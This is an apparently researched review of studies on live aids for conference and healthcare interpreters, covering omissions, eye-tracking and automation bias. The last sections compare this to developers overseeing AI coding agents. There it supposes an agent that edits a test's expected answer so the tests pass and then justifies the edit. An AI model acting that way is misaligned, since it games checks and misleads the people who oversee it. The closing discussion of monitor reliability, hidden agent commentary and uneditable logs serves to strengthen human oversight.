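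She also counted omissions leniently, including a sentence only if all of it was missing. In a 2015 experiment that Prandi discusses, Biagini included partial omissions and found that about two thirds of correctly translated terms came with some loss of content. His participants searched for terms by hand, and his speeches were less carefully controlled, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, counting only entirely missing sentences probably makes translations look much more complete than they are.

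Prandi's students always had an aid when they interpreted, so her results show which aid interferes least but not whether any aid is better than none. Students who know little about a topic would make some severe errors even without an aid. She did notice one problem that an aid can create by itself. Students sometimes gave an adequate translation, then needlessly corrected it when a different one appeared on the screen.

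### The right number in the wrong sentence

Frittella (2023), in *Usability research for interpreter-centred technology*, studied what happens to the rest of the message when professionals use a live aid. She tested SmarTerp on five conference interpreters, then tested an improved version on ten others. They interpreted an English speech about African trade and mining into Italian. For the second test, she used a recording in which the software worked as intended except for leaving out one item.

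Frittella gave every passage a score. An interpreter got 100% for a complete translation or a rewording that lost nothing, 30% for a vague summary, and zero for leaving something out or seriously changing its meaning. The averages for the ten interpreters in the second test varied a great deal with the structure of the passage:

- An acronym by itself scored 100%.
- A list of three unfamiliar terms scored 99%.
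- Three terms joined by an argument scored 45%.
- Two figures about different countries and products, one after the other, scored 55%.
- A formal opening, in which the speaker greeted several officials by name and title, scored 60%.

Interpreters' results differed between the two passages with three terms, although both put the same number of difficult items on the screen. In the list, the interpreter only had to read the terms out. In the other passage, the speaker argued that a certain type of coal can store more gas, which makes it commercially attractive to extract methane from it. Only two interpreters conveyed this in full. Two gave part of it, four fell back on a general statement, and two lost the meaning altogether. One of them kept most of the technical vocabulary but lost the argument, speaking of "an interesting coal matrix" that could store hydrocarbon and methane.

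Interpreters sometimes got even simple items wrong. When the speaker put Africa's economic output at 3.42 trillion dollars, SmarTerp displayed the correct Italian word, *bilione*. Italians rarely use it, and it looks like the English "billion". Six of the ten interpreters said *miliardo*, which means billion, so their figure was a thousand times too small. Two of the six first said *bilione* and then changed it. Frittella thinks that deciding whether to trust the display left them no attention to check whether the figure was plausible.

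An interpreter can repeat a number correctly and still misinform the audience by attaching it to the wrong product. The speaker said that Madagascar had produced about 58,000 metric tons of nickel in 2021, and then that "Namibia's diamond production amounted to 2.52 million carats" in 2018. SmarTerp displayed both numbers and the word "nickel", but not "diamond production", because the software didn't classify that as a technical term. One interpreter told the audience that Madagascar had produced 58,000 tons of nickel and Namibia "2.52 million of nickel".

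The interpreter was probably still busy with Madagascar when the speaker moved on to diamonds, and missed the change of subject. When 2.52 million appeared on the screen, "nickel" was still highlighted, so the interpreter probably took the number to refer to nickel. Another interpreter in the test said this highlight had confused him.

Frittella's method starts with the individual word and works outwards to the sentence, the text, the context and finally the speaker's purpose. The first four steps give these results for the Namibian figure:

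| Level | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Is the number correct? | Yes, it is 2.52 million |
| Sentence | Does it belong to the right thing? | No, the interpreter attached it to nickel instead of diamonds |
| Text | Does the passage mean what the speaker meant? | No, the diamonds have disappeared |
| Context | Would an informed listener find it plausible? | No, the whole world produced only about 2.5 million tons of nickel in 2021 |

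Desmet and colleagues scored only numbers, and their method would give the interpreter full marks for both figures. But a listener would conclude that Namibia produced about as much nickel as the entire world. Six of the ten interpreters either named the wrong product for Namibia or left it out. Leaving it out does less harm, because a listener who hears "2.52 million carats" can guess that the speaker meant gems.

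Other passages followed the same pattern. In the formal opening, SmarTerp displayed people's names and organisations but not their job titles, and all ten interpreters tended to drop the titles. One introduced Rwanda's trade minister as someone "from the Ministry of Trade and Industry". Four called a woman "Mr" although the speaker had said "Ms". In another passage, the speaker gave the market value of AngloGold Ashanti and mentioned in passing that it was the largest mining company with headquarters in Africa. The interpreters averaged 90% for the company and its value, but only one conveyed the remark accurately, while seven left it out and two got it wrong.

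The interpreters also mispronounced 30 of the 70 names they had to read aloud. Several leaned towards the screen and squinted at the long ones, sometimes missing the next few words of the speech.

These results do not show whether the display caused the losses or only failed to prevent them, because Frittella had no group working without SmarTerp, and interpreters who work unaided also make mistakes in the words around a number. But several of her participants said they had missed parts of the speech while looking at the screen or waiting for an item to appear. One added that if you have not understood the overall message, "you can't do much with the suggestions".

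### A transcript of the whole speech

If interpreters lose the words that a display leaves out, a designer could show the whole speech as a running transcript. Frittella suggests that this might suit numbers better, since it would keep each figure together with the thing it describes. A 2001 experiment cited by Desmet and colleagues supports this idea. Interpreters who had a written copy of the speech made 53% to 68% fewer errors with names and numbers. But they had the copy from the start, whereas a live transcript grows line by line as the speaker talks.

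Rodríguez González and four colleagues at the University of Surrey tested a live automatic transcript with 16 professional conference interpreters. They published the results in Corpas Pastor and Hidalgo-Ternero (2023), *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Interpreting Technologies SAY IT AGAIN 2023*. The interpreters worked remotely from English into Spanish or French, and most had over 1,200 hours of simultaneous interpreting experience. After a warm-up, each interpreted four speeches of about five minutes from a European Parliament debate on the environment. Two speeches were dense in vocabulary and two were fast, and the interpreters had the transcript for one of each kind.

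Unlike the experimenters in Ghent, the Surrey researchers scored everything the interpreters said. They found 1,031 errors without the transcript and 745 with it, a drop of 28%. Most kinds of error became less frequent:

- Substitutions, where the interpreter says something different from the speaker, fell from 324 to 182.
- Grammatical errors fell from 88 to 36.
- Additions, where the interpreter says something the speaker didn't, fell from 28 to 16.
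- Omissions fell from 547 to 452.
- Errors of style, which here include hesitations and other breaks in fluency, rose from 44 to 59.

Since a clumsy phrase matters less than a false statement, the researchers also weighted the errors. They deducted 0.25 points for a minor error, 0.5 for a major one and 1 for a critical one, and calculated the score as

(words spoken − points deducted) ÷ words spoken × 100

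With the transcript, the average rose from 98.24% to 98.92% for the dense speeches and from 97.93% to 98.18% for the fast ones. These differences look small because the formula divides by the number of words the interpreter spoke. The deductions fell from 389.25 points to 282, again by 28%, so the transcript prevented serious errors as well as trivial ones.

The loss of style is small, at less than one additional error per interpreter, but listeners may still notice it because halting speech is tiring to follow even when it is accurate. The researchers suggest that the interpreters needed practice with the transcript, or that reading a full text while listening and speaking added too much to their load. Seeber's model would predict the extra load, but here the benefit was clearly larger.

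As in Ghent, omissions fell the least of the common errors. They fell by 17%, while substitutions fell by 44%, so omissions rose from 53% to 61% of all errors. The drop in omissions was smallest in the fast speeches. The two experiments used very different aids, one showing bare numbers to students and the other showing complete text to professionals, which makes the shared pattern more convincing. Omissions are probably harder to reduce because interpreters can use the screen to correct a word they were about to say, but cannot use a visible word if they have run out of time. For a person overseeing an AI agent, the equivalent of an omission is a fault that passes without a response, which is the error an aid would need to prevent.

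In the Surrey experiment, as in the Ghent one, the aided speeches always came last. This is a bigger problem in the Surrey experiment because all the speeches came from the same debate, and the interpreters learned the topic only just before they began. By the time they had the transcript, they had already interpreted two speeches and a warm-up about the same policy and knew much of its vocabulary. Some of the 28% therefore probably comes from familiarity with the subject. Measuring how much would require another experiment in which half of the interpreters did the aided speeches first.

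## How live aids split an interpreter's attention

Several of Frittella's interpreters found the screen distracting, yet the Surrey interpreters did better with a whole transcript, so distraction evidently depends on more than the amount of text. Psychologists have theories about when a second source of information helps, and several teams have tested live aids by recording where interpreters look.

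### Why a second source can help or hurt

Seeber built his model on Wickens's theory that people have separate supplies of attention, known as multiple resource theory. Wang, Wang and Yuan (2025) explain in *The function of ASR-generated live transcription in simultaneous interpreting* that the theory also separates focal vision, which people use to read, from ambient vision, which they use to keep track of their surroundings.

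Seeber assigns any two simultaneous tasks a conflict value of 0.2 and adds roughly another 0.2 for each category they share. Hearing the speaker and hearing one's own voice conflict at 0.8 because both are perceptual, verbal and auditory. Reading a caption while listening conflicts at 0.6 because the two tasks use different senses. Working out where on the screen to look is spatial as well as visual, so it conflicts with listening at only 0.4. If the theory is right, captions should disturb listening less than a second voice in the headphones would, and a purely spatial cue, such as a coloured bar beside a line, should disturb it even less.

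Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller and other educational psychologists developed to improve teaching, describes a split-attention effect. It occurs when people must combine sources that make sense only together, such as a diagram and a list of labels on the next page. They have to hold part of one in memory while they search the other. An interpreter has this problem when the screen shows "2.52 million" and only someone who was listening knows the number refers to diamonds.

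The redundancy effect occurs when a second source repeats what a person already understands from the first, so reading it and matching it to the first takes effort and adds nothing. Peng, Wang and Chen warn in *Multimodal input in computer-assisted simultaneous interpreting* that a transcript could burden interpreters in this way. But they also cite work by Leahy and Sweller on an advantage of text, which stays available while spoken words have to be remembered. A transcript is redundant while an interpreter is catching every word, but it may become a great help within the same sentence if they miss a name.

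Moving between sources also takes effort. To use help on a screen, an interpreter has to find the right words, match them to what they heard and then pick up the speech again, which has continued in the meantime. *From sight to insight*, by Guo, Xie and colleagues, describes an experiment by Zou, Carl and Feng in which professionals had the text of the speech in front of them and typically read each passage about four seconds after hearing it. At 120 words a minute, that is a gap of eight words, so an interpreter may be hearing one phrase while reading an earlier one and saying a third.

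### What an eye-tracker can show

Researchers divide the screen into areas, such as the captions and the speaker's face. They record fixations, the brief periods when the eye rests on one spot, and calculate each area's share of looking time, the average length of a fixation and how often the gaze moved in or out of an area. Many treat these figures as measures of attention because of the eye–mind hypothesis, which Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed in 1980 in a theory of reading. It holds that people process whatever they are looking at, with no appreciable delay.

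This assumption is less reliable for interpreters because they can listen to the speaker wherever they look. The students Guo and colleagues tested spent 85% of their looking time on a live transcript but estimated that it took only 54% of their attention. They may have underestimated how much they read, but both figures could also be right, because the students divided their looking between the transcript and the speaker's face, and their attention between reading and listening.

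Fixations are also a doubtful guide to effort. Yuan and Wang (2023), in *Cognitive processing of the extra visual layer of live captioning*, recorded about three fixations a second when interpreters had captions and two when they did not, and concluded that captions increased cognitive effort. Peng and colleagues found shorter fixations when interpreters saw a transcript as well as the video of the speaker, and concluded that they were working more efficiently. Anyone who switches from watching a face to reading would be likely to show both patterns, because the eye moves along text in short stops, so neither pattern shows how hard the interpreters were working.

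### Where interpreters look

Yuan and Wang had 13 trainees interpret an English speech into Chinese on Zoom, half with live captions and half without. Peng and colleagues had 30 master's students interpret four English speeches into Chinese, one with sound alone, one with video of the speaker, one with an error-free transcript, and one with both video and transcript. In Macau, Guo and colleagues had 27 students with little experience interpret a four-minute Chinese speech into English with a live transcript.

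In *Eye-tracking visual attention of professional interpreters during technology-assisted simultaneous interpreting*, Su and Li tested 14 professionals in both directions between Chinese and English. The interpreters' screen showed the speaker's slides, with captions in the speaker's language and machine-translated subtitles at the bottom.

| Study | Usable eye data | Share of looking time | Did people who looked more interpret more accurately? |
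|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Wang | 11 trainees | captions 76%, face 21% (passages dense in numbers and names) | Not tested |
| Peng and colleagues | 24 students | transcript 93%, speaker 4% (with both on screen) | Not tested |
| Guo and colleagues | 23 students | transcript 85%, speaker 15% | Not tested |
| Su and Li | 14 professionals | captions 39%, subtitles 16%, the rest on slides or elsewhere | Only with Chinese subtitles, when interpreting into Chinese |

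The row for Peng and colleagues lists the larger figure under the text, although their paper attaches it to the video. That appears to be a mistake in the paper, because the rest of their analysis implies the opposite, and 27 of the 29 students whose results they used said they had concentrated on the text.

Text draws the eye strongly even when the only alternative is a face. Students told Peng and colleagues that the transcript made listening easier and supplied words they could use, while two said they saw nothing helpful in the speaker's expressions or gestures. The professionals spent just over half of their looking time on the two machine aids, but they also had slides that covered the same content.

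The interpreters also preferred to read Chinese, their own language, and looked at it more than at English in both the captions and the translated subtitles. Five of the 11 whom Su and Li interviewed said they had noticed this, and one explained that with only a moment to spare, they would read the Chinese first. As a result, the interpreters favored the captions over the subtitles by a much wider margin when the speaker spoke Chinese than when the speaker spoke English.

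Individuals vary widely around the average. Among the students in Macau, one never looked at the speaker, and another spent only 2.5% of their looking time on the transcript.

### When they switch

Yuan and Wang's trainees looked at the captions when they were most likely to need them. In the second when a number or name appeared on screen, almost all recorded gaze was on the captions and none was on the speaker's face. At other times they looked back and forth between the two. They switched four or five times per passage, about as often in passages full of numbers and names as in plainer ones.

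The researchers suspect that trainees looked away when they came across mistakes in the captions. Zoom's captions happened to have every number and name right but got some other words wrong. The researchers did not check whether glances away followed errors, so boredom or habit could also explain the pattern.

Peng's students said they glanced at the speaker during pauses, when they had attention to spare or when they were struggling to keep up. Ten of the 27 who relied mainly on the text found it hard to combine reading with listening. One said, "If I tried to watch, I missed the audio". The other 17 said they could easily choose between sources, and two students put listening first.

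In Macau, 19 of the 27 students said they divided their attention automatically. They read the transcript from top to bottom, rarely going back, and in 74% of cases they looked at a sentence before they began to translate it. So they were using the text to produce their translation and seldom to check it afterwards.

This habit went with a long delay. The students started each sentence 12 seconds after the speaker on average, compared with three to seven seconds in the earlier studies of Chinese-to-English interpreting that Guo and colleagues cite. According to their statistical model, the delay grew from about six seconds at the first sentence on a page to almost 20 at the tenth. Several students said that seeing the complete text made them feel they had to translate all of it.

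The experiment's design probably made the delay worse. Guo and colleagues split the speech into three parts so that the text of each fitted on one screen without scrolling, and students could finish one part before pressing a key to start the next. A student could therefore fall far behind and still have all the text on screen. In a real meeting, the speaker would continue and the text would scroll away. The experiment also had no condition without a transcript, and beginners may lag badly even without one. It does show that some people will pace themselves by the text instead of the speaker when the text stays available.

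### Whether looking improves the translation

On-screen text clearly helped. In Yuan and Wang's study, the error rate on passages dense in numbers and names fell from 54% to 23% with captions, although Wang and colleagues report that the captioned half came second, when the trainees knew the topic better. Peng and colleagues varied the order of their speeches and still found a clear benefit. Quality, scored out of 24 for completeness, fluency and language, averaged 13.5 with sound alone, 14.0 with video, 16.8 with a transcript and 17.5 with both. The difference video made was small enough to be due to chance.

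Interpreters who look at live aids more are not necessarily more accurate. Su and Li found no relationship between time spent on the captions and accuracy in either language direction, although the captions were what their professionals looked at most. Time spent on the translated subtitles was linked to higher scores only when the interpreters worked from English into Chinese, and the effect was small. Spending an extra ten percentage points of looking time on the subtitles was associated with a score about 0.13 points higher on an eight-point scale.

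Most scores were already above seven, which left little room for any effect to appear. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because interpreters who are coping well have more time to read. Su and Li suggest that the subtitles let people check their understanding, and one interpreter described comparing the Chinese translation with the English they had just heard. If so, the subtitles helped by giving interpreters a second translation in their strongest language.

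Other research suggests that looking at a live aid helps somewhat. Robert, de Boe and Saxena found that interpreters performed better with a transcript, but that paying attention to it had only a limited positive effect, which varied greatly between interpreters. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, interpreters who relied mainly on their eyes were more accurate but less fluent than those who relied mainly on their ears.

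The total time an interpreter spends looking at the transcript may be the wrong thing to measure. Su and Li describe an experiment by Defrancq and Fantinuoli that recorded, for each number, whether students seemed to look at the transcript. Students interpreted numbers best when they seemed to look. One glance at the right moment can help an interpreter get a number right, but a minute of steady reading may add little if they already understand the speech.

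### What an interference score of 13.2 means

Wang and colleagues interviewed Yuan and Wang's 13 trainees after they had interpreted with and without captions. Nine said the captions had helped, three found them disruptive and one did not use them. Yet seven of the 13 said that interpreting was harder with captions. Those who found the captions helpful rated their usefulness at 3.1 out of 5, while those who found them distracting rated the distraction at 4.3.

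These answers are compatible, because an aid can demand effort and still prevent errors. To describe the effort, Wang and colleagues used Seeber's model to calculate an interference score. Ordinary simultaneous interpreting scores 9. Reading captions at the same time adds two demands, locating the text and reading it, which count as 1 each. Each of these also conflicts with listening and with verbal thought:

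- Locating the text adds 0.4 for its conflict with listening and 0.5 for its conflict with verbal thought.
- Reading the text adds 0.6 and 0.7.

The total is therefore 9 + 2 + 2.2 = 13.2.

Like Seeber's own totals, 13.2 is a prediction from assumed values, and nobody measured it in the trainees. It also depends on how the analyst sorts the tasks. Wang and colleagues counted reading as part of producing the translation. Counting it as part of listening would have given 13.8 from the same values.

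The score also leaves out any work that the captions save, such as remembering a name or straining to catch a number. On a shortened version of the NASA questionnaire, Peng's students reported a lower overall load with a transcript than with sound alone. Peng and colleagues cite a similar result from Li and Chmiel, who studied professionals and also used brain recordings.

Differences in the text may partly explain why Peng's students found the task easier while half of Wang's found it harder. Peng's transcript had no errors, but Zoom's captions had some. The captions can also arrive six to ten seconds late, according to Zoom figures that Wang and colleagues cite. Some of the trainees who disliked the captions complained about the delay and about how the captions' rhythm clashed with that of the speech.

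The model is more useful for showing where the difficulty comes from than for measuring it. Wang and colleagues calculate a score of only 8.8 for an interpreter who stops listening and translates from the captions alone. According to the model, reading is no harder than listening, and the extra load comes from doing both. That gives interpreters under pressure a reason to drop one, and if they stop listening, they depend entirely on the captions being right.

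### Features that guide attention and features that take it

The evidence so far favours text that stays in one place, appears soon after the speaker's words and does not change after that. Su and Li's subtitles did change. English and Chinese order their phrases differently, so the software often translated the start of a sentence provisionally and rewrote it later. One subtitle began "have learned the basic" and then became "students who have learned the basic knowledge online". An interpreter who had already started to speak had to follow the correction or ignore it. One interpreter reported revising their own translation whenever the subtitles changed word order. The captions were steadier, which may be one reason they attracted more attention.

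Text that does not follow the speech can also take up attention, because people have to search it. *Investigating the Effect of Presentation Mode on Cognitive Load* tested this with ordinary slides and no machine aid. In the 2025 experiment, 19 professionals and 17 students interpreted four parts of a speech by Singapore's prime minister. One part came with video of the speaker, one with slides, one with both side by side, and one with slides and the video in a corner. Each slide had a topic sentence and four key phrases.

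In parts lasting under two minutes each, the students looked at the screen 39 to 55 seconds longer with slides alone than with the other layouts. Their average score was also lowest with slides alone, at 16.4 points compared with 19.0 to 19.3 for the other layouts. The professionals also looked longer at the slides, but their scores stayed between 21.1 and 21.5. The students may have been looking for a phrase that matched what they were hearing, while the professionals may not have needed one.

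This is weak evidence for any particular layout. Each layout was used for a different part of the speech, and one part may have been harder than the others. The difference in the students' scores could also be chance. Another analysis in the same paper ranks the corner layout lowest, which does not fit the averages. The eye-tracker treated the whole screen as one area, so it could not show how people divided their time between slides and speaker. The paper recommends the side-by-side layout because professionals looked at the screen less with it, but their scores give no reason to prefer it.

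Choosing how much text to show is harder. Isolated numbers or terms take little reading but split attention, while people are tempted to read all of a full transcript. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheung and Li in which even single-line captions made interpreters less fluent.

Of the 27 students in Macau, 21 wanted a transcript of the speech, and ten of those also wanted help with difficult items. Only three wanted the difficult items alone. Highlighting numbers and terms within a transcript might combine the advantages of both, since colour can direct the eye without adding words. But the students' preferences do not show that highlighting would improve their work. It can also misdirect people, as when a highlight led one of Frittella's interpreters to attach a figure for diamonds to nickel.

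People can also learn to use a display more selectively. Huang and Xu (2026), in *Training Interpreting Learners to Collaborate with Captions and Subtitles during Simultaneous Interpreting*, designed a course around learners' needs and tracked their eye movements. The training made learners switch more flexibly between sources without making them rely more on the text. The student in Macau who hardly looked at the transcript had learned similar control without help, after finding the transcript distracting during practice and deciding to ignore it. Eye-tracking data cannot show whether such control also makes translations more accurate.

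## What happens when the aid is wrong

The live aids in most of these experiments were almost always right. Frittella and colleagues point out that researchers have usually tested interpreting tools with scripted speeches or mock-ups. Such tests leave out the failures that occur with live software.

An aid can display something false, such as a wrong number, which the person then repeats. It can also fail to display something it should, so that the person misses a problem they would have caught alone. A developer watching an AI agent might stop a good run because of a false alarm, or accept an altered test because no warning appeared beside it.

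### False outputs and false silences

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of failure in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). In a simplified flight simulation, eighty students had to keep a marker on target while watching gauges for events that needed a response. Some of them also had a computer aid, usually correct, that announced events and recommended what to do. The gauges were always accurate.

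When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who relied on it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the correct reading was in front of them.

Psychologists explain such errors with two overlapping ideas, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is a failure of monitoring, in which people check a machine less than they should because it has worked well so far. Automation bias affects how people decide, and includes trusting a machine's output too much or assuming that nothing is wrong because it gave no warning. A complacent developer never opens the file that the agent edited. Another developer may open it, see that the expected answer has changed, and still accept the agent's explanation, which is automation bias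 without complacency. The two often occur together, since someone who doesn't look has only the machine's output to go on.

Complacency is hard to prove from a single mistake. Nobody can check everything, so even a person who sensibly checks a sample of a reliable machine's work will miss some of its failures.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Practice alone doesn't cure complacency, and working in a team doesn't protect people from automation bias. If competing tasks are the trigger, interpreters should be very susceptible, because listening and speaking compete for their attention. A developer who answers email while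 an agent runs is in a similar position.

### Captions with planted errors

Li and Chmiel's 2024 experiment, described by Su and Li, tested how an aid's errors affect interpreters by controlling how many errors there were. Twenty-three professionals interpreted a recorded speech without captions and with simulated captions of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80% precision. Captions made the interpreters more accurate with names, numbers and other key words at every level, even at 80%, where roughly one word in five was wrong.

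Li and Chmiel also recorded theta power, the strength of certain slow brain waves that tend to grow with mental effort. Theta power was significantly lower with captions at 100% and 80% precision than without captions, but not at 95% or 90%. The interpreters' own ratings of their load showed no such drop.

Oddly, the benefit did not shrink steadily as precision fell, which it should have done if errors simply made captions harder to use. Captions with a few errors may be the most tiring kind, because interpreters can rely on them but still need to check them. At 80% precision, interpreters may have stopped checking and used what they could. That would be worrying, because their lower effort would then be a sign of less scrutiny.

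Chance is a simpler explanation. With only 23 people, the load could have fallen by similar amounts at all four levels and reached statistical significance at only two of them by luck. A significant result at 80% and a non-significant one at 90% don't show that the two levels differed. Speaking also disturbs brain recordings. The experiment is decent evidence that captions needn't add to an interpreter's load overall, but it gives no reason to think that worse captions are easier to work with.

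The improvement in accuracy is more convincing, though an average can conceal what happens at the errors themselves. Suppose that an interpreter gets 60% of names right without captions, 90% when the caption is right and 20% when it is wrong. If the captions get 80% of names right, the interpreter's average is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

In this invented example, the interpreter improves from 60% to 76% overall but does far worse than before when the caption is wrong. There could be a similar split behind overall scores like Li and Chmiel's. Only an experiment that scores performance on wrong captions separately can rule this out.

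### When the text contradicts the voice

Interpreters often receive a copy of a speech before the speaker reads it out. Since speakers depart from their scripts, the professional rule is to follow the voice when the two differ. In *Multimodal processing in simultaneous interpreting with text*, Chmiel, Janikowski and Lijewska tested whether interpreters follow this rule. They had 24 professionals listen to a speech while reading its text, and planted contradictions between the two in some of the numbers, names and ordinary words.

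The professionals mostly followed the text when it contradicted the voice. Guo and colleagues cite figures from this experiment showing that the professionals were accurate on 90% of items where text and voice agreed and 25% where they didn't. Contradictory text reduced accuracy, but Chmiel and colleagues found no evidence that matching text improved it. The professionals were most accurate on numbers in all conditions, possibly because numbers have simple equivalents in other languages.

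Chmiel and colleagues offer two explanations. One is the Colavita effect, in which people who are presented with a sight and a sound at the same time respond to the sight and may overlook the sound. The other is that the interpreters noticed the conflict and chose the text because it seemed safer.

The explanation matters because a rule for handling contradictions can't help an interpreter who never noticed one. An interpreter who chose the text may have had good reason, especially since Guo and colleagues mention that the speech had a challenging accent. A script normally comes from the speaker, so it is a fair guide to what the speaker meant. An automatic caption looks much the same on a screen but deserves less trust, because it is only a machine-generated estimate of what the speaker said.

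Guo and colleagues gave their 27 students in Macau good captions, with about 3% of the words wrong and sentences arriving about a second late. Some students still worried that errors could mislead them, particularly with accented speakers. Others valued the text as a way to check their own work. This was sensible because the captions were usually a better record than a beginner's memory, but someone who treats them as the standard will also copy their errors.

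The students' long delay made those errors harder to catch. On average, they first looked at a sentence roughly four seconds after they started hearing it, and began to translate it about eight seconds later. By then they could still see the text but no longer hear the sentence, so to notice a wrong word they had to remember the sound well enough to compare the two.

In a comparison of four conditions, 27 trainee interpreters did better with live captions than with no text, but worse than with a written copy of the speech. Caption errors and delay may each explain part of that gap, since a written copy has no caption errors and lets an interpreter read ahead.

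### Consulting the aid when the voice is gone

Real software produces too few errors to study easily. Defrancq and Fantinuoli, in *Automatic speech recognition in the booth*, tested a running transcript with highlighted numbers on students who had never used one. The software had 96% precision, and the students interpreted almost all types of number better with it. They consulted it for just over half of the numbers. If the software's errors were spread evenly, a student would have consulted it for a number it had got wrong only about once in every 50 numbers.

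Defrancq and Fantinuoli report some evidence that students relied too much on the transcript, and some that having it available reassured them. The two effects could be related, since an interpreter who feels safe may listen less closely.

People who consult an aid for only half of the numbers seem to be using it prudently, when they need it. They need it most when they have failed to catch a number themselves, and then they have nothing to compare the aid's number with. If the speaker says "forty-seven" and the screen shows "74", a student who heard the number can see the mistake, but one who heard only that there was a number has to trust the screen.

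### A dose in minutes

The pilot study *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting* (Tan, Orăsan and Braun, 2025) traced how particular caption errors carried over into what interpreters said. Four recent graduates interpreted scripted consultations between a kidney specialist and a patient, in English and Chinese. The video stopped after each utterance and the transcript then appeared, so the interpreters did not have to speak over the specialist. Between 15% and 20% of the words in the English transcripts were wrong.

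Despite these errors, the full transcript improved the interpreters' average score from 96.6% to 98.8%, using a version of the formula from the Surrey experiment. Omissions fell from 101 to 26, which suggests that people can use a transcript to fill gaps if they have time to read it. Substitutions fell only from 60 to 50. Some of those that remained came straight from the transcript:

| What the doctor said | What the transcript showed | What the interpreter told the patient |
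|---|---|---|
| Take 60 mg of prednisone daily | 60 minutes daily | Take it for about 60 minutes a day |
| You don't have oedema (swelling caused by fluid) | "You don't have", with the last word missing | You don't have allergies |
| You have congestive heart failure | "Congested portfolio" | Nothing about heart failure, and an invented remark about having had some checks |
| Your diabetes has not been well controlled | The same, correctly | Your diabetes has been well controlled |

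With the dose, the interpreter acted on a false output. With oedema, the transcript had a gap, and the interpreter filled it with a guess. The interpreter evidently noticed that "congested portfolio" made no sense but did not recover the diagnosis, so the patient never heard it. To correct an error, a person needs the right information as well as the knowledge that something is wrong. People also make mistakes when the aid is right, as the interpreter did with diabetes.

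An accurate but incomplete aid can also lead people to omit information. One doctor said that two blood values had improved, but the interpreter's screen showed only terms and numbers. The interpreter reported that the values "are 1.6, 50 and 70" and left out the improvement.

Three of the four interpreters believed they relied mainly on listening and turned to the transcript only when they struggled. But they repeated its errors, which, along with a preliminary look at their eye movements, suggests that they used it often. People's own reports are therefore a poor guide to how much they depend on an aid. One interpreter said she sometimes checked what she had said against the transcript afterwards, which would have confirmed the wrong dose. Another said that a full transcript let her put less effort into listening.

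Tan and colleagues also tested bullet-point summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the transcript. The summary changed "60 minutes" back to "60 mg", and the interpreter who used it gave the dose correctly. Average quality was 98.7%, almost as good as with the full transcript. But ChatGPT worked out the unit from the context, without the audio, so it could not have corrected the dose if the speech recogniser had turned 60 mg into 16 mg. A tidy summary also removes phrases like "congested portfolio", which show the interpreter that the software has gone wrong.

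Four trainees are too few to determine from the scores which aid is best. The individual errors are more informative, because they show a person passing on a false output despite being able to hear the original and having time to think.

### How reliable an aid has to be

An aid that is wrong too often is worse than none. In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies of aids that diagnose a situation, such as alarms. People performed better as the aid's reliability rose, but below an estimated 70% they did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability affected performance more when people were busy. Wickens and Dixon infer that busy people chose to depend even on a poor aid to save their attention for other tasks.

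Simple arithmetic explains why there is a break-even point and why it moves. Let p be the share of cases in which the aid is right, G the accuracy a person gains in those cases, and L the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. The aid improves average accuracy if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (G + L)

The imaginary interpreter above gained 30 percentage points from a correct caption and lost 40 from a wrong one, so captions would have to be right more than 57% of the time to help on average. A better interpreter might get 80% of names right unaided, 95% with correct captions and 45% with wrong ones. The gain is then only 15 points and the loss 35, which raises the break-even point to 70%. People who are already good gain less from an aid relative to what they can lose, so they need a more accurate one. Chmiel and colleagues' professionals are an extreme case. They gained nothing measurable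 from matching text, so even rare contradictions would have lowered their average.

The captions in Li and Chmiel's experiment and the transcripts in Tan and colleagues' pilot were at least 80% accurate, and both helped overall, as Wickens and Dixon would predict. The comparison with their prediction is loose because these percentages measure word accuracy. A caption can have 95% of its words right and still miss every name, and one wrong word was enough to make the prednisone dose wrong.

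The break-even point also gives all mistakes equal weight. An aid that helps with ten routine remarks and garbles one dose improves the average, but no hospital would accept it. An aid for overseeing an AI agent would be just as unacceptable if its one mistake were to label the deletion of a customer database as safe.

A more reliable aid may also make people less watchful. In experiments covered by Parasuraman and Manzey's review, people overlooked more failures when an automated system's reliability was constant than when it varied. Suppose an automated check misses 10% of an agent's harmful actions and a watchful developer catches half of those, so 5% get through. If a better check misses only 2%, the developer may stop looking and catch none of them. Only 2% then get through, but a company would be wrong to count the developer as a second safeguard. Rare faults also make watching harder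 for other reasons, even without an aid.

### Why a person needs a second source

An interpreter can catch a wrong caption because the speaker's voice reaches them without passing through the captioning software. When the speech recogniser turned "milligrams" into "minutes", the interpreter could still hear what the doctor had said.

The two sources are not completely independent. A strong accent, a bad line or an unfamiliar name can defeat both the recogniser and the listener. How much this matters can be worked out for an imaginary check that overlooks 10% of faults and a person who overlooks 40% when working alone:

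- If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both (0.1 × 0.4).
- If the faults that fool the check always fool the person as well, 10% get past.
- If the person looks only when the check raises an alarm, 10% get past, however good they are.

Adding a person therefore helps only if they examine something other than the check's output and can recognise some faults that the check can't.

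A developer who reads only an AI agent's commentary has no such second source. Suppose the agent, asked to fix failing tests, changes an expected answer and explains that the test was out of date. The same model made the edit and wrote the explanation, so if it was wrong about what the function should do, the explanation will contain the same error and won't contradict the edit. The developer can judge only whether the explanation sounds plausible. That check was enough to expose "congested portfolio", but language models seldom write such obvious nonsense.

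One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues guessed that only about 10% of an agent's explanations are wrong. If so, the commentary is well above Wickens and Dixon's break-even point and probably helps on average, but it is also reliable enough for people to stop questioning it. Having a second model summarize the commentary would not solve this problem, for the same reason that ChatGPT could not recover what the doctor said. The problem is also a good argument for Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's commentary from the model that checks its commands.

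Developers can get better evidence by comparing the old and new versions of a file, reading the commands themselves, running tests that the agent had no permission to change, or checking a log of the agent's actions that the agent cannot edit. This evidence shows what the agent did, but developers still need to know what the task required to judge whether those actions were right.

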